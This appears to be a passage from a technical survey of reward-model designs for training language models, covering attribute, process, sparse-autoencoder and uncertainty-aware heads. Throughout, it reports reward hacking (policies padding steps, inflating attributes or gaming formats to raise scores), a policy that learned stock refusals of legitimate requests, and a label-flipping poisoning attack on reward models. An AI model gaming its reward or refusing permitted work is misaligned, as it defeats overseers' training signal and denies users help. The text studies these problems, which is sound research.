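The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who trained regression models with either one output or five on the same HelpSteer2 answers. The model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the one that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4%. The extra attributes clearly didn't help, but the difference is too small to show that they did harm. A Bradley-Terry model trained on new preference labels for the same answers scored 92.7% when the loss gave more weight to strong preferences.

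Ratings and preferences each lose some information. When annotators gave two answers the same helpfulness rating, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A preference label alone treats a pair rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7%.

NVIDIA's next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has no attribute ratings for its reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar heads on about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Collecting comparisons isn't necessarily cheaper than collecting ratings, since each pair still needed three to five annotators, some with degrees or work experience in the subject.

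The stronger reason to use attribute scores is therefore that developers can inspect them. When ArmoRM scores one answer above another, a developer can list how much each attribute contributed to the difference and check whether length played a part. These explanations depend on the quality of the labels, though. An output called "honesty" predicts the honesty rating that GPT-4 would give, and that rating might partly reflect how confident or well written the answer is.

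Developers can also use one set of attribute scores to train policies with different priorities. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combined pairs of ArmoRM's attributes in a fixed proportion to label preference pairs, then trained a small Llama policy on them. In principle, the labelers who always want a short answer and those who always want a detailed one can each have their own weights. But a policy trained on one weighted sum has a fixed balance, so each new balance requires training another policy.

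The SteerLM method avoids this by training the policy to write answers with requested attribute values. Wang, Dong and colleagues requested the maximum of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity, which gave better answers than requesting 4 for those two. Their SteerLM policy scored higher than their PPO policy on one of three chat benchmarks (8.28 against 8.13 out of 10 on MT Bench), lower on another and about the same on the third.

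More scores also give the policy more errors to exploit, because it can raise the total by inflating any attribute with a positive weight. But combining scores can also average out their errors. If five scores have independent errors of the same size, the error of their average has a fifth of the variance of a single score's error. Attribute scores that come from the same hidden state probably share many of their errors, however, so the real benefit is likely to be much smaller.

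### Three heads for safety and helpfulness

The strongest result in favor of attribute scores comes from models that read images as well as text. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three reward heads on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same data. GPT-4o had rated each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and had chosen how to weight the two ratings for each prompt. The overall score was their weighted combination.

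The single-head design predicts only the overall score. The sequential design first trains separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, then freezes them and trains a small network to combine their scores into an overall score. The parallel design trains heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score together on a shared transformer. In all three designs, Wen, Yang and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, using only the overall score.

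In the table, accuracy covers only pairs whose overall scores differ by at least 2. The win rates are against the starting policy on the BeaverTails-V benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. An attack succeeds if the policy gives harmful help. The last column is the share of useful answers on SIUO, a test in which a harmless image and a harmless question become risky together.

| Reward head | Accuracy | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Successful attacks | Useful answers |
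|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 92.2% |
| Single | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 46.7% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 95.8% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 95.2% |

The policy trained with the single head ended up giving stock refusals to dangerous and legitimate requests alike. This made attacks less successful but ruined the policy as an assistant. The labels hadn't rewarded this behavior, since under the rating instructions a refusal without an explanation gets 0 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness. A refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative gets 2 for harmlessness. The single head must have scored stock refusals too high, and the policy learned to exploit that error.

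The comparison may not be entirely fair. The parallel head's figures match those for the full Pragma-VL method, which also trains the policy to recognize visual risks before reinforcement learning starts, and the paper doesn't specify whether the other two policies had this training. But in a separate test without this training, the method still had win rates of 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness, far higher than those of the other two heads.

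Wen, Yang and colleagues also prove that parallel training leads to lower error than the other two designs as the amount of data grows. They argue that each attribute rating gives the shared network extra information about the same answer. This works best when the attributes are related to the overall score, so the correlation that makes them less informative to a person can make them more useful for training. The proof assumes that the shared model can fit all the ratings at once. The attribute scores also may not faithfully explain the overall score, which has its own output and needn't equal a weighted sum of the other two.

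Training with a scalar head doesn't always cause this collapse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used one to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy, and its score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues raised a newer Llama policy from 62.4 to 87.0 in the same way. Language models judged both results, as in Pragma-VL, but neither policy collapsed into refusals.

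Pragma-VL differs from these cases in ways that probably made a single score harder to learn. It used fewer than 8,000 preference pairs and a much smaller model, and its two goals conflict on many prompts. The single head's accuracy of 79% is also surprisingly low, given that the parallel head predicted the same overall score with 96% accuracy. A better-trained single head might not have failed so badly. The result is good evidence for using separate labels when safety and helpfulness conflict, but the size of the benefit may not generalize beyond the one dataset and one starting model tested.

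### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

Scoring each step separately matters most for long reasoning. Suppose a policy attempts a word problem in five steps and makes an arithmetic mistake in the fourth. A checker that looks only at the final answer returns 0, and GRPO then makes every token in the solution less probable, including those in the three correct steps. The penalties on correct steps tend to average out, because those steps appear more often in solutions that succeed, but this can take many samples.

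A reward that arrives only at the end is called a sparse reward. The term is unrelated to "sparse head", which means a head that computes a score from a few active features. A scalar head also gives a sparse reward.

An outcome reward model scores a solution by its final result, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. A PRM can use the same architecture as an ordinary reward model, with a training target at the end of every step instead of only at the end of the answer.

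*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both of its reward models gave a probability after every step, but they learned from different labels. The outcome model's label recorded whether the final answer was right and was the same for every step of a solution, while the process model's label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct.

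The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Every policy was first trained to imitate human-written solutions and then generated 96 solutions per problem. The system chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Further training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
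|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| None | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforced on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Reinforced with outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reinforced with process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Either reward model greatly reduced both kinds of error, while training on final answers alone left the reasoning as faulty as before. The process model had no clear advantage over the outcome model. The rates in the last column are imprecise because annotators often disagreed about whether a step was wrong. For the last two policies, the rate ranges from about 0% to 7%, depending on whether one or both annotators had to find a mistake.

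The results were similar partly because the outcome model's predictions agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. Perhaps recognizing correct steps is the easiest way to predict a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset, where it is hard to reach the right number through bad reasoning. They also had few step labels, so they started the process model from the trained outcome model, which made the two more alike.

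PRMs did better than outcome models on harder mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that several later studies found them more effective at improving mathematical reasoning. The best known of these, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, also released PRM800K, a public dataset of human step labels.

### Where step labels come from

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it contained wrong information or had to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every step before the mark as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. They removed about a fifth of the data because of disagreement or ambiguous problems, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

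The main automatic method for labeling steps is to have a policy finish the solution many times from each step and score the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations from the end of step 3 succeed, step 3 gets 0.75. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used automatic labels to train a PRM for mathematics, with the final answer to each problem as the only human input.

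This method replaces human annotators with computation. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. The labels are also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.15 for six successes out of eight. *R-PRM* (2025) adds that they are biased. A policy can repair a mistake, which gives the wrong step a high score, or fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard.

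To reduce these errors, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines success rates with a language model's judgment of each step. Another remedy is to check the steps with software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that trains step scorers on labels from formal verification tools, which need no annotators.

### Combining step scores

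How to combine the scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses this rule. The product penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, about the same as two steps at 0.77. This is reasonable if every step is another chance to go wrong, but it also lowers the score of a solution that shows its work in more detail.

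If each score is instead the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, as it is when labels come from continuations, the scores should not be multiplied. A solution whose chance stays at 0.5 through ten steps would get about 0.001, although it succeeds half the time. The score after the last step is enough to choose between finished solutions.

For training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the total as a sum of the step scores in which earlier steps can count for less. With a plain sum, the policy can raise its reward by splitting or padding its work, because ten steps at 0.8 add up to 8, while four steps at 0.95 add up to only 3.8.

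Rewarding the change in the score removes this loophole. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 before the first step and 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 after steps one to four. The steps then receive rewards of +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and 0. The third step is penalized, and a step that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward. The rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, however many steps the solution has. But a policy can still gain reward from steps that look convincing and raise the PRM's estimate without justification.

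Rewards can also be given to single tokens. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so each token's term can serve as its score. PRIME, described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), uses an implicit PRM to give token-level rewards alongside an outcome reward. It keeps updating the PRM while the policy trains, which, according to the survey, makes PPO more efficient.

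### Do step scores help in reinforcement learning?

In an early experiment, *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, using PPO with a reward after every step. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set of problems. Using the PRM to choose among the trained policy's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. Selection therefore added slightly less than training on GSM8K but more than twice as much on MATH. The gain from training is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only final answers might have produced part of it.

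Reasoning models then made great progress without step scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says DeepSeek R1's training on reasoning was based only on outcomes. It adds that many people believe OpenAI used PRMs for its reasoning models, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained them.

Papers from 2026 raise concerns about using PRMs as the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic errors in those scores without reasoning any better. Policies also overoptimize ordinary reward models, but a PRM gives them a chance to exploit an error at every step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects more broadly that PRMs bring back the opaque, exploitable learned scorer that checkers had made unnecessary.

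A common compromise is to use a checker to determine whether the answer is right and step scores only for finer distinctions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PRMs can give high scores to wrong solutions that read well. It therefore adjusts each solution's process score according to whether the final answer was right, then adds it to the outcome reward. This is most useful when all the sampled solutions to a problem succeed or all fail. The outcome rewards are then identical and provide no learning signal for GRPO, but differences in the process scores can still guide the policy.

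The compromise helps only if the PRM is accurate on the problems it scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing PRMs typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. Step scores matter most when every attempt at a problem fails, but such problems tend to be hard, so the scores may be least reliable there.

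Correct steps are harder to define outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies a PRM to systems that search for documents before answering. Each step must be logical and agree with the retrieved text, so the PRM writes out a judgment that covers both. An explanation of opportunity cost is harder to divide into steps that can be scored separately. It might open with a story that seems irrelevant until the last sentence, and a score for the opening alone would not reflect the story's purpose.

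## Sparse heads: scores built from a few interpretable features

A structured head explains a score through attributes that someone had to label, and a high helpfulness score still doesn't show what made the answer helpful. Sparse heads are meant to explain scores without attribute labels. They compute the score from features that a language model has already learned from ordinary text, using only the few that are active in a given answer.

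### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because a language model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Its encoder turns the hidden state h into feature activations z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

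z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The matrix W has one row for each of the M features, b is a learned offset, and dᵢ is feature i's direction in the hidden state. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder produces 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.4 and K is 2, the activations become 0, 3.1, 0 and 2.4.

Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ, so it needs text but no labels. Because only K features can be active at a time, the SAE reconstructs h most accurately if each one captures something that recurs in many texts. Some SAEs replace the top-K rule with a penalty on the total activation, which lets the number of active features vary.

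### SARM step by step

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model with an SAE inside it. The team built it from Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The SAE was first trained on hidden states from the language model's middle layer as it processed about 1 billion tokens of web text. These were taken only at the last token of each sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark, so its hidden state reflects the sentence as a whole more than any one word. The 8B model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The SAE has 16 times as many features (65,536), and K is 3/64 of the hidden size, so 192 features are active at once.

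They then discarded every layer above the middle one, which left about 4.3 billion parameters, including the encoder. A linear head with one weight per feature reads the encoder's output at the answer's last token:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

All but 192 of these terms are zero. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the head and the remaining layers on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

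The features were labeled by running answers from RM-Bench through the finished reward model and recording the passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described what each feature's passages had in common. Some features rarely activate, so they have no description.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose a user asks how to read a coworker's browsing history. Answer A declines and suggests talking to the coworker, while answer B gives instructions. The weights in the table come from SARM, but the activations are invented. A real answer would have 192 active features instead of two.

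| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Adds to A | Activation in B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | 1,000 | +0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice | +0.00076 | 500 | +0.38 | 500 | +0.38 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | 0 | 0 | 800 | −0.70 |
| Score | | | 1.09 | | −0.32 |

The gap of 1.41 gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. The general advice feature adds the same amount to both answers, so the gap comes entirely from the other two features. This breakdown is exact because the head has no other input.

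A real breakdown would be much longer. If all 192 contributions were the same size, the ten largest would make up only 5% of the total. A smaller K would shorten the list, apparently with little loss in performance. The 3B model scored between 62.0 and 62.9 on RewardBench 2 as K rose from 48 to 240.

### Benchmark results

The version of SARM built on the 8B model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. Most of SARM's lead comes from the Ties domain, where it scored 79.6 against 71.7. It did slightly worse on factuality and safety. SARM had the highest score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but scalar heads trained on far more data now score above 84.

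When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned features are better than random ones. When they trained the SAE on every token instead of the last token of each sentence, the score fell to 71.5. Neither experiment compares SARM with a scalar head on the same half of the network.

The upper layers may add little, so a scalar head at the middle layer might do as well as SARM. In tests with the 28-layer 3B model, SARM scored 36.2 with the SAE at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14, 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28. An interpretable head can evidently be accurate, but it is unclear whether sparsity itself improves accuracy.

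### Editing a reward model by its feature weights

Since the score is a sum, a developer can change how the reward model scores answers by adjusting one weight, without retraining. In the worked example, doubling the weight on ethical considerations adds 0.71 to answer A's score and nothing to B's, which raises A's predicted chance of winning from 80% to 89%.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with safety. They used RM-Bench to find the feature most closely associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for the right answers to safety prompts but hardly changed for all the other answers, including wrong answers to the same prompts.

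Part of this result is guaranteed, because the edit cannot change the score of an answer in which the feature is inactive. The experiment suggests that this feature is active mainly in safe answers, but it covers only one feature, chosen because it had the strongest association with safety. Zhang and colleagues also plot the scores without measuring accuracy. If the feature responds to phrases typical of refusals, the edit could also harm policy training, because the larger weight gives more reward for those phrases even when the request is harmless.

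Edits to ordinary reward models provide broader evidence. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers in two versions, one with formatting such as headings and bold text and one without. They found the ten SAE features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the easy pairs, where formatting had favored the right answer, and by about 1 point on the normal pairs. A cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states, cut overall accuracy from about 70% to between 48% and 60%.

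An edit that helps one reward model can harm another. When Sun and colleagues switched off in a Tulu model the formatting features they had found in a Skywork model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy pairs. The overall average dropped by 6.5 points.

### Do the features mean what their labels suggest?

Preference training leaves SARM's encoder fixed but updates the layers below it. This changes the encoder's inputs, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require features to keep their original meanings. GPT-4o's feature descriptions are still current because they come from the trained reward model. But after preference training, a feature may no longer have the single clear meaning that the SAE's training was expected to give it.

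Sun and colleagues' results suggest this drift could be substantial. They applied SAEs for the base Llama 3.1 8B model to reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B or its Instruct version. The SAEs reconstructed the hidden states well up to layer 9, but the error grew by orders of magnitude in later layers. SARM's encoder reads layer 16 of the 8B model, well past that point, but SARM may drift less because its lower layers train with the encoder already in place. Repeating the reconstruction test on SARM after preference training would show how much those layers changed.

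The descriptions can also make features sound more desirable than they are. One passage that activates the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions, so a policy might gain reward by ending every answer that way. Two of the three sample passages for "calculations and programming" contain a final answer in a box, so that feature may respond partly to the box and reward wrong solutions that have one.

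Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward solutions and found a small set of features that separated the two groups. The features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, although "good reasoning" would have been a natural label for them. The final answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones.

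People tend to agree with GPT-4o about a feature's general topic. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o rated 500 randomly chosen features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched exactly for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. But both judged each feature from the passages that activated it, so they could make the same mistake about what it responds to.

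### SparseRM and concept bottlenecks

One way to prevent drift is to freeze the whole language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *SparseRM*, using other researchers' published SAEs. They counted how often each feature was active in chosen and rejected answers, then kept the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For a new answer, SparseRM measures how far the hidden state extends along each of the 256 features' directions, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score. Only this network needs training, on roughly 1,000 preference pairs.

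SparseRM's scores are harder to explain than SARM's. The measurements are rarely zero, and the small network mixes them, so the score isn't a sum with one term per feature. The table shows how accuracy varied with the network's inputs when the language model was Gemma 2 9B. The first two datasets test safety and the third tests truthfulness.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
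|---|---|---|---|
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Measurements along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Measurements along the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions kept nearly all the useful information in the hidden state, but SAE activations did about as well as random directions. SARM's head also takes SAE activations as input, though SARM's lower layers can adapt to make them more useful.

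A concept bottleneck computes the score only from concepts that people chose in advance. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and readability. Its reward model scores an answer on each concept and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM does. All ten concepts count toward every final score, so the design is closer to a structured head than to a sparse one.

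The concepts have clear names from the start, but they again require labels. Labeling ten concepts for 10,000 preference pairs takes 100,000 judgments. Laguna and colleagues reduce this number by choosing which judgments to collect. Their method prioritizes cases in which several plausible versions of the reward model make confident but conflicting predictions, because a label there would rule some versions out. A label adds little information when every version predicts roughly even odds.

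On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the labeler, this method improved the concept scores faster than requesting labels at random. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same. Simply requesting labels for the most uncertain concept scores had no clear benefit.

### Inspecting a finished reward model

Developers can also use an SAE to study a reward model without changing its head. Shi and colleagues trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained SAEs on the models' hidden states. This order avoids the drift problem. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers, and kept the 32 that GPT-4o rated most relevant to safety.

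They used these features to find the training pairs with the strongest safety signal, changed the data, and trained new reward models. The table shows RewardBench results for the 3B model.

| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Flip 5% of labels, chosen at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip 5% of labels, chosen by reward gap | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Flip 5% of labels, chosen by safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |
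| Remove 4% of pairs, chosen by safety features | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Flipping the labels that the features picked out greatly reduced safety performance without hurting chat performance, so the features seem to track safety rather than general quality. Removing the pairs with the weakest safety signal helped a little. An attacker could use the same method, since flipping just 0.5% of the labels lowered the safety score to 86.9.

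An SAE added after a reward model is trained can't fully account for the model's scores. If the SAE takes the same hidden state h as a scalar head with weights u, feature i adds zᵢ × (u · dᵢ) to the score, where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The SAE's reconstruction ĥ is imperfect, so a remainder of u · (h − ĥ) can't be attributed to any feature. *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, lists this remainder among its limitations. SARM avoids it by computing the score from the features alone.

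### Training a policy with a sparse head

Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with SARM, so its resistance to overoptimization and its reward variance remain untested. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes monitoring unreliable SAE features during policy training as future work. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE in policy training to decide which tokens get credit, rather than to compute the reward.

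Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to filter data for DPO. The policy wrote one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and they discarded the pair if SparseRM scored the supposedly incorrect answer higher. After up to five rounds, the policy scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, 60.4% on Red-Teaming and 65.2% on TruthfulQA. With a filter that used the whole hidden state, the policy scored 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9%, although that filter was slightly more accurate on labeled pairs.

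Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more reliable on answers unlike the training data. The advantage is consistent but small. With 1,000 test pairs, the SafeRLHF figures have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The safety tests also measured only whether the policy gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one. They did not evaluate answers the policy wrote itself.

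Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, went further and used PPO to train policies against a sparse head. Their head learns 1,024 features, which they call factors, directly from preference pairs instead of using a pretrained SAE. Neither the activations nor the weights can be negative, and training pushes them toward zero.

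The sparse head helped a weak reward model much more than a strong one. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, it scored 72.5 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for a scalar head. It raised a Skywork model's score only from 93.1 to 93.6. It also reduced the correlation between length and score on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 0.49 to 0.12, although accuracy on those pairs stayed well below the 50% expected from guessing. In a best-of-N test, the scalar head led to overoptimization but the sparse head did not.

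The PPO results are less convincing. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average over eight tests rose from 67.5 to 75.0, while five rival methods averaged between 65.9 and 68.6. (The paper reports a starting average of 62.8, but its eight scores average 67.5.) Nearly all of the gain came from a reading test and a trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the policy may have learned to answer in the format the test requires. For a second Llama policy, the average rose only from 62.1 to 62.3, and four of the five rivals did better.

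Two experts also compared answers from the trained and untrained versions of the first policy on 50 prompts. They preferred the trained version in 51% of comparisons and the untrained one in 31%, and rated the rest as ties. This suggests training improved the answers, but training with a scalar head might have improved them too.

The factors are hard to interpret. GPT-5's descriptions of the factors with the largest weights include "unsafe direct compliance" and low-quality or meaningless output. No factor can lower a score, so if these descriptions are right, the head rewards some of the behavior it should discourage. When Duan and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, they listed one factor under both safety refusals and unsafe compliance. A developer who raised that factor's weight to make a policy safer couldn't predict whether the change would encourage refusals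 or unsafe compliance.

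## Distributions and ensembles: reward models that express uncertainty

Scalar, structured and sparse heads all give a definite score to every answer, even one unlike anything in their training data. If a reward model also estimated how uncertain each score was, developers could discount uncertain scores before a policy learned to exploit them.

### Two reasons to doubt a score

If some labelers enjoy jokes in an explanation of opportunity cost and others find them unprofessional, a reward model can't reliably predict the next label, even after training on thousands of such jokes. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels don't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. If a policy explains opportunity cost in Welsh verse and the training data contain nothing similar, the reward model has no good basis for predicting labelers' verdicts,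 even though they might all agree. Labels on similar answers would reduce this uncertainty.

A head that outputs a distribution instead of one number can describe how much labels vary. An ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models that score the same answer, can reveal unfamiliar answers because its members tend to agree on answers like their training data but may score others differently. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) combine the two designs in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to separate.

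### Heads that output a mean and a variance

Lou and colleagues' reward model, URM, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each attribute in HelpSteer2. One way to train it is to make the recorded ratings as probable as possible under a normal distribution. For a rating R, that means minimizing

loss = log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

If half of a group of similar answers are rated 1 and half are rated 3, the loss is lowest at μ = 2 and s = 1, so the head learns how much the ratings vary. The other method draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over the draws, this loss is (R − μ)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0 however much the ratings vary.

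The table shows RewardBench scores for both methods and for a plain attribute head, starting from two existing reward models with 8 billion parameters.

| Head | Built on Skywork | Built on FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Original scalar head | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One number per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Mean and variance, fitted to the ratings | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Mean and variance, random draws | 92.9 | 89.9 |

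The version that learned the spread of the ratings did slightly worse than the plain attribute head. The best version used the loss that gives no incentive to learn that spread, so its advantage probably comes from something else, perhaps the random noise in training.

### Quantile heads and risk-averse training

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two groups of labelers who disagree. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids this limit by predicting quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The loss for learning it adds 0.9 for every point by which a rating is above the prediction and 0.1 for every point by which it is below. The total loss is lowest when 10% of ratings are above the prediction.

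Dorka's reward model, QRM, uses the same 19 attributes as ArmoRM and a similar gate, but predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 5% to 95%. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, negligibly higher than ArmoRM's 90.8. The gate averages the attributes' quantiles, which can hide conflicts between attributes. If an answer is certain to get 0 for one attribute and 1 for another, and the two have equal weight, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the answer looks uncontroversial.

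The distribution is most useful when developers want to avoid very bad answers. Dorka replaces the average score with

utility = average of −exp(−λr)

which penalizes low scores more than it rewards high ones. With λ = 2, an answer that certainly scores 0.5 has a utility of −0.37, while one equally likely to score 0 or 1 has −0.57. Dorka trained one Llama 3 8B policy on this utility and another on the average score. The risk-averse policy ended with higher scores in the bottom quarter of the distribution and about the same average. However, QRM supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that people would see fewer bad answers.

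Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a quantile head to correct GRPO. They adjust the head's intervals on held-out data until about 90% of the true ratings fall inside them. A wide interval then reduces an answer's advantage. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip and the policy writes four answers. A good one scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, which raises the group's average to 9. GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Their method multiplies each advantage by

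signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this answer)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the interval, and the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. The method also divides by the signal's standard deviation instead of the group's.

Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 4. The padded answer's advantage falls to about +0.38, but the good answer's becomes −0.20. The method compares every answer with the unweighted average, which the padded answer inflates, so training continues to make the good answer less likely.

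Pan and colleagues tested only how well the head predicts ratings. On the half of the UltraFeedback test set with the narrowest intervals, it explained 79% of the variation in ratings, compared with 77% for the best rival method. In their abstract, they claim less reward hacking, but they report no experiments that train a policy. The 90% coverage also depends on new answers resembling the held-out ones, which becomes less true as a policy trains. A quantile head won't necessarily give the Welsh sea shanty a wide interval.

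### Three rules for combining an ensemble's scores

If the members of an ensemble give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k, developers need a rule that turns them into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty: mean − λ · (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

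This variance measures disagreement about a single answer, whereas reward variance measures the spread of scores across different answers. In the following example, each rule picks a different answer. The penalty uses λ = 0.5, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-N tests.

| Answer | Five members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | **3.0** | −1.0 | 1.0 |
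| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| C | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | **2.0** |

Ranking by the mean selects A, even though one member scores it very low. Ranking by the worst case selects B, which has the lowest mean but consistent scores across members. Penalizing variance selects C, because the members' scores for it differ only slightly.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

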